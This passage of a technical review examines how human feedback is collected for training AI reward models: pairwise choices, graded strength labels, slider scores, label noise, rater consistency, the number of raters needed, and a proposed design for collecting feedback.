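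A researcher can also leave out pairs at random and use a model to estimate the missing results. The experts in the aesthetics study compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs for each type of painting. To check that this was enough, the researchers had an AI model judge all the pairs, then ranked the paintings from half of its answers. This ranking correlated at 0.99 with the one from all its answers, and most of the improvement came well before half the answers were included. The AI model's errors may differ from people's, so this is only a rough guide to how many human choices a project needs.

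Collecting more choices can't show how good the texts are in absolute terms. If all 100 are poor, the choices look the same as if all were good, so a researcher can't use the ranking to decide whether any is fit to publish. In the aesthetics study, the researchers solved this by combining the two formats. They took a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on closely and used them as fixed points to convert the ranking into scores from 1 to 5. The Elo and Bradley–Terry methods then gave scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. The scoring that supplied the fixed points took about 7 of the project's 115 hours.

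## Human feedback for training AI systems: formats in use and what the evidence recommends

Developers of AI models face the same choice between scores and comparisons whenever they pay people to judge a model's responses. A program can check whether a sum is right, but it can't check a story in that way. So people mostly judge things that have no agreed right answer, and these are hard to judge consistently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge responses, even though they had the strongest models.

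### From a judgement to a reward

Training takes far more judgements than people can give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters. Usually a rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, R, and predicts the rater's choice with the Bradley–Terry model, where R is the natural logarithm of a response's strength:

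P = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

P is the chance that a rater prefers A, and exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. If A's reward is higher by 1, P is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, P is 88 per cent. Once the reward model fits the raters' choices, developers train the AI model to produce responses with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same equation but trains the AI model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

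Rewards learned from choices are only relative, like any ranking made from pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one reward model, trained on pairs, whose rewards ran from about −33 to 3. A single reward meant little without the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The paper also describes models trained to predict raters' scores (regression), whose rewards stayed mostly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. But a model that learns to predict scores also learns the raters' habits in using numbers.

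Either method could in principle use magnitude estimates. If a rater thinks A is three times as good as B, the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, could serve as the difference between their rewards. Taken literally, a difference of 1.1 means that raters would choose A 75 per cent of the time, but a rater who thinks A is three times as good would presumably choose it almost every time. Developers would therefore have to estimate from data what difference in reward corresponds to "three times as good".

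### What unreliable labels do to a reward model

Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and random slips reverse a quarter of the labels. The share of labels that favour A falls to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70 per cent. The difference between the rewards shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still has the higher reward. A test that only counts how often the reward model picks the right response would hardly detect the change.

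Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found this pattern after reversing some of the labels in a public dataset of choices between AI responses. With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, the accuracy of a small reward model fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward difference between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for the small model, and 33 per cent for a larger one. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were wrong, which makes them pure noise, the picks were no better than random ones, but the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of responses grew. Wu measured the quality of the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have rated them.

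Noise also makes a reward model rely more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with pure noise.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while reversing them on the closest 30 per cent nearly destroyed it. Real raters probably make mistakes most often on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and an unsure rater would get about half of them right, so the experiment exaggerates the harm from mistakes on close pairs.

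### Formats from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's choices between pairs of short segments of behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists their study among those that used hundreds of labels. When researchers applied the approach to language models, raters often disagreed. According to the survey, paid raters of summaries agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of choices. In a later project on following instructions, raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, even after the researchers screened them.

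Some developers began using graded answers to capture the strength of a preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a handbook, describes how Meta used them for its Llama 2 model. If one response scores 5 and the other 2, the training subtracts a margin of 3 from the difference between their rewards, which pushes the reward model to give them rewards that are further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished at larger scale. The most common practice is still to reduce graded answers to a winner and a loser.

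Since 2024, published projects have used a range of feedback formats. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) describes PRISM, in which 1,500 people held 8,011 live conversations with AI models and rated the responses themselves. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 annotators scored 21,362 responses, and NVIDIA's two later datasets added graded choices. Three projects from 2026 cover research reports (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*), answers to search queries (*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*) and responses that draw on what an assistant remembers about its user (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*).

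| Project | What the rater gives |
|---|---|
| PRISM | A position on a slider from 1 to 100, with the number hidden |
| *HelpSteer2* | Scores out of five for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024, and Wang and colleagues, 2025 | One of six answers, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | The better of two reports, with no tie, and a short reason |
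| *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* | Scores for each answer on fixed requirements such as safety, then a side-by-side ranking |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | One of five answers, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, including "about the same" |

None of these projects uses open-ended magnitude estimation, which seems to be rarely used for training reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rankings, numerical ratings, judgements on individual rules and written critiques as alternatives to pairwise comparisons, and says pairwise comparisons are popular because they are simple and fit models of choice. Companies may collect other kinds of judgement privately.

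Annotators using closed scales still need calibration. In NVIDIA's 2025 dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, one vendor's annotators mostly gave firm answers such as "better", while another's clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but add that one vendor's prompts may have been easier. If the vendors' habits caused the gap, "better" reflects a weaker preference from the first vendor than from the second, and a training method that uses the strength of the answers will treat the two as equal.

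Published agreement figures can also overstate how consistent the raters were. For the 2024 dataset, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, of 0.489 between raw answers. They then kept the three most similar answers to each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those differed widely, which raised the kappa to 0.843. Excluding pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. The three most similar of five answers will look alike even if all five are guesses, so filtering may well give cleaner training data, but the filtered figure doesn't measure the raters' consistency. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, and 0.389 for preferences based on the separate scores in HelpSteer2. The raw figure of 0.489 for direct choices in the same collection suggests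 that raters agree somewhat more when they compare responses directly, although the two analyses may not have covered the same samples.

Several projects ask raters to explain their choices, partly as a check on quality. Wu tested how far such reasons can be trusted by having fifty people choose between pairs of AI responses. On 200 occasions, the next page showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They noticed 9 per cent of the time, and many of them justified the rejected response. The response they had chosen was no longer on the screen, so people might notice more often if they wrote their reasons with both in view. Still, a plausible reason is weak evidence that the label is right.

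### How often people repeat their choices

If people judge the same pair twice and give different answers, at least one of the two labels misrepresents what they prefer, or they had no settled preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured this inconsistency in October 2026. Ten participants rejudged 75 pairs after three days without seeing their earlier answers. The responses in each pair answered a question the participant had previously asked ChatGPT.

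The last column of the table assumes that a rater favours one response and picks it with the same probability each time. If that probability is 80 per cent, two answers match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent.

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Implied chance of picking the favoured response |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
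| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

By this estimate, raters go against their own leaning in about one label in five, which is within the range where the reward differences in Wu's experiment halved. The comparison is rough because the repeat test counted a change to "about the same" as a mismatch, although it isn't a reversal, and because Wu reversed labels that already contained human errors.

The sample is also small, at 75 pairs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57 to 79 per cent, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance. The researchers still relied on that gap and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the model untested on the close pairs that raters find hardest.

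Slider ratings can be even less stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Of the 44 cases with identical text and a gap that large, the researchers attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, as with the greeting. They thought 14 came from preferences formed on the spot, as when someone gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These explanations depend on the researchers' reading of each case. Because no format can measure a preference that doesn't exist, an unstable rating of "Hello" is weak evidence that magnitude estimation or sliders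 are hard to use.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. For requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent raters gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. A simpler explanation may be that a rater who gives nearly everything a 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

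People repeat their answers more often when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a scale that went up to 5, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed. Out of 24 repeated ratings of each kind, 16 matched the first rating exactly for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. These samples are small too, and the annotators judged similarity, not preference.

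### How many raters each response needs

Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement between raters using PRISM's slider. They converted 100 exchanges, each with two responses, to speech. Each of 94 people then rated about 20 exchanges, either all in text or all in speech. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters. The correlation was 0.24 for a single text rater and 0.31 for a single speech rater. The table uses the standard formula for averaging k raters, k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the correlation for one rater.

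| Raters per response | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Researchers usually call reliability above 0.5 moderate and above 0.75 good. Broukhim and colleagues therefore recommend three or four raters for moderate reliability and about nine for good reliability, whereas NVIDIA's datasets use three to five. Part of the disagreement arises because some raters give higher scores overall, which matters less when one person rates both responses and only the difference counts. The recommended numbers apply to slider scores and are probably higher than a project needs if it only collects choices between responses.

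Nine raters for every response would be expensive. Broukhim and colleagues suggest having an AI model rate the responses first, since people agreed more on pairs whose AI ratings were far apart. Using three human raters per pair, but only two for those, would cut the cost of rating them by about a third.

Ranking whole systems is a different problem, because judgements on many prompts count towards the same result. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 120,000 choices between synthetic voices in ten Indian languages. The researchers found that, with about 1,000 sentences, 100 to 200 raters were enough to put five to seven systems in a stable order. They avoided absolute ratings because these depend on each rater's calibration.

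Broukhim and colleagues also compared time and effort, which few studies do. Speech trials took 136 seconds on average and text trials took 79, but the two groups rated the task as about equally difficult. Speech trials took longer because participants had to listen at a fixed pace.

### Do strength labels improve reward models?

Asking raters how strong a preference is pays off only if the training makes use of the answer.

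In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training on their six-answer choices. The first used only the winner of each pair. The second subtracted a margin of 1, 2 or 3 from the reward difference, as Meta had done. The third weighted each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. They also tried starting from a reward model already trained on the separate helpfulness scores. The table gives the results on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs with known winners.

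| Use of the strength labels | Training from scratch | Starting from a model trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The model trained on the scores alone reached 93.0 per cent, below the best result, which came from combining scores with weighted choices. The gains are small, and in 2025 Wang and colleagues wrote that RewardBench had become too easy and contained clues that gave away the right answers. When the 2024 team used the three methods to train the AI model directly with DPO, the results on a harder test differed by at most 0.3 points, well within the margin of error.

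*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals of how strongly raters prefer one response over another. The method sorts pairs from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. It can sort each rater's pairs separately to allow for raters' different habits. On MultiPref, where raters had marked each preference as slight or clear, sorting by these labels improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could be chance, while sorting by how many of the four raters agreed improved it by 3.0 points. Sorting by response time, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger, performed poorly, perhaps because raters also had to fill in reasons and categories.

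Agreement among raters thus indicated the strength of a preference better than people's own reports did. Measuring agreement requires several raters per pair, but a project that already pays for them can estimate strength without asking anyone for a number.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, September 2026) reported larger gains using NVIDIA's 2025 dataset. The researchers trained models with DPO and used an existing reward model to compare each one with a plain DPO version on 800 prompts. Adding margins from the strength labels produced a win rate of 51 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters, no better than chance, and 55 per cent for one with 8 billion. Their full method, which also corrects for response length and estimates how much to trust the labels for each kind of prompt, reached 65 per cent with the larger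 model.

Much of that gain probably doesn't come from the strength labels. Without the adjustment for each prompt, the method with margins and length correction won 57 per cent of the time, while SimPO, an existing method that corrects for length but ignores strength labels, won 59 per cent. Khorasani and colleagues ran each method only once, and humans did not judge any of the comparisons.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes avoiding numbers by asking which of two preferences is stronger. This removes the need for a private scale, but a person would have to read two prompts and four responses to give one answer, and the paper's instructions are for an AI annotator. None of these experiments used open-ended magnitude estimates. So far, even coarse strength labels have brought modest gains at best, and raters probably could not supply a much finer signal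 consistently.

### A design for collecting feedback

The evidence supports seven steps for projects that collect more than a plain choice from raters. Researchers have tried some of these steps on AI feedback, while the evidence for others comes from experiments with sentences, search results or simple stimuli.

| Step | Tried on AI feedback? |
|---|---|
| Ask for magnitudes only if the training uses them | Partly: tests covered coarse strength labels, not open-ended numbers |
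| Keep a reference item and earlier answers visible | No, except side-by-side scoring of generated text |
| Use short batches in random order | Partly: one study checked for drift and order effects |
| Hide repeated items | Yes, as a way to measure consistency |
| Normalise by rater | Partly: one method compared strength within each rater |
| Combine pairs with a few anchored scores | Partly: tests combined pairs with a full set of scores |
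| Publish repeat consistency | No test of its effect on the resulting models |

The best feedback format depends on the training method. If training uses only which of two answers is better, the extra effort of magnitude estimation is wasted. If it also uses the strength of the preference, and several people judge each pair, how much they agree may be a good enough measure of strength. Otherwise, a few labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are the safest choice, because raters know how to use them and developers have already trained models on them. Open-ended numbers need a pilot that compares them with these labels for the same amount of raters' time.

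A project that does use numbers should not make raters remember the ones they gave earlier. It can show all the responses to a prompt together, as RankME did for generated text, with the rater's earlier numbers next to them. A reference response with a fixed number helps most when a rater judges only one response at a time. The reference should be of middling quality, since ratings in the usability study bunched around a reference task that was far too easy. References add to the reading, and each kind of prompt may need its own, because a good answer about tax law doesn't help a rater judge a poem. Nobody has tested whether a visible reference still helps when the responses are too long for one screen.

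Batches of about 20 pairs seem safe for closed scales. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, ratings neither rose nor fell over 20 trials, even though people worked faster towards the end. Open-ended numbers can drift more, so a better starting point for magnitude estimates is batches of eight, the size used in the largest crowdsourcing study of them. Each rater should get a separate random order, because the previous item affects the next rating. Broukhim and colleagues also found that people rated the second response in a pair about 2.6 points higher out of 100, so each response should come second in half of its ratings.

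Hidden repeats show how far a rater's answers can be trusted. For choices, the measure is the share of repeated pairs on which the rater picks the same response again. To estimate a rate of around 70 per cent to within 5 points, a project needs about 320 repeats in total, or 3 per cent of the work if it collects 10,000 choices. Numerical scores allow a finer check. If a rater's second scores average 1.2 times the first ones, the scale has drifted upwards by about 20 per cent. If the averages match but individual scores halve or double, the scale is steady but the judgements are noisy. Swapping the two responses on the repeat, as in the similarity study, also identifies raters who prefer one side of the screen. Some repeats should come days later, since raters may remember an answer they gave ten minutes ago. Greetings and other items on which nobody has a preference make poor repeats.

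Normalisation would be risky for data like PRISM's, because participants rated their own conversations, and dividing by a person's average would partly erase real differences in how well the models served them. If items are assigned to raters at random, a project can use geometric-mean normalisation, and can also adjust for each rater's spread if it doesn't need the ratios. Comparing the strength of preferences only within each rater, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, makes fewer assumptions, because it requires only that a rater's stronger answers mean stronger preferences. When several vendors supply the labels, developers should also compare the vendors' answers on a shared set of pairs before pooling the labels.

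Pairwise choices and scores complement each other. When raters in the 2024 NVIDIA dataset had given two responses the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases, so choices can reveal differences that five-point scores miss. Scores show whether either response is good enough to use. NVIDIA collected scores for every response, but the study of Chinese paintings suggests that a small set of items with agreed scores can anchor a ranking made from pairs. This has not been tested on AI responses, so the size of the set needed is a guess. Adding an option such as "neither response is valid" takes little effort and identifies pairs in which the preferred response is also bad.

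Finally, a dataset should report how consistently raters judge repeated items, as well as how often raters agree with each other before any filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most datasets of human feedback contain no repeated items, so nobody can calculate repeat consistency afterwards. This consistency limits how accurately any reward model can predict people's choices. The reward model in the October 2026 study predicted 72.8 per cent of the "much better" choices correctly. If people pick their favoured response about 85 per cent of the time on such pairs, a perfect model would score roughly 85 per cent, so this model is closer to the limit than a comparison with 100 per cent would suggest.
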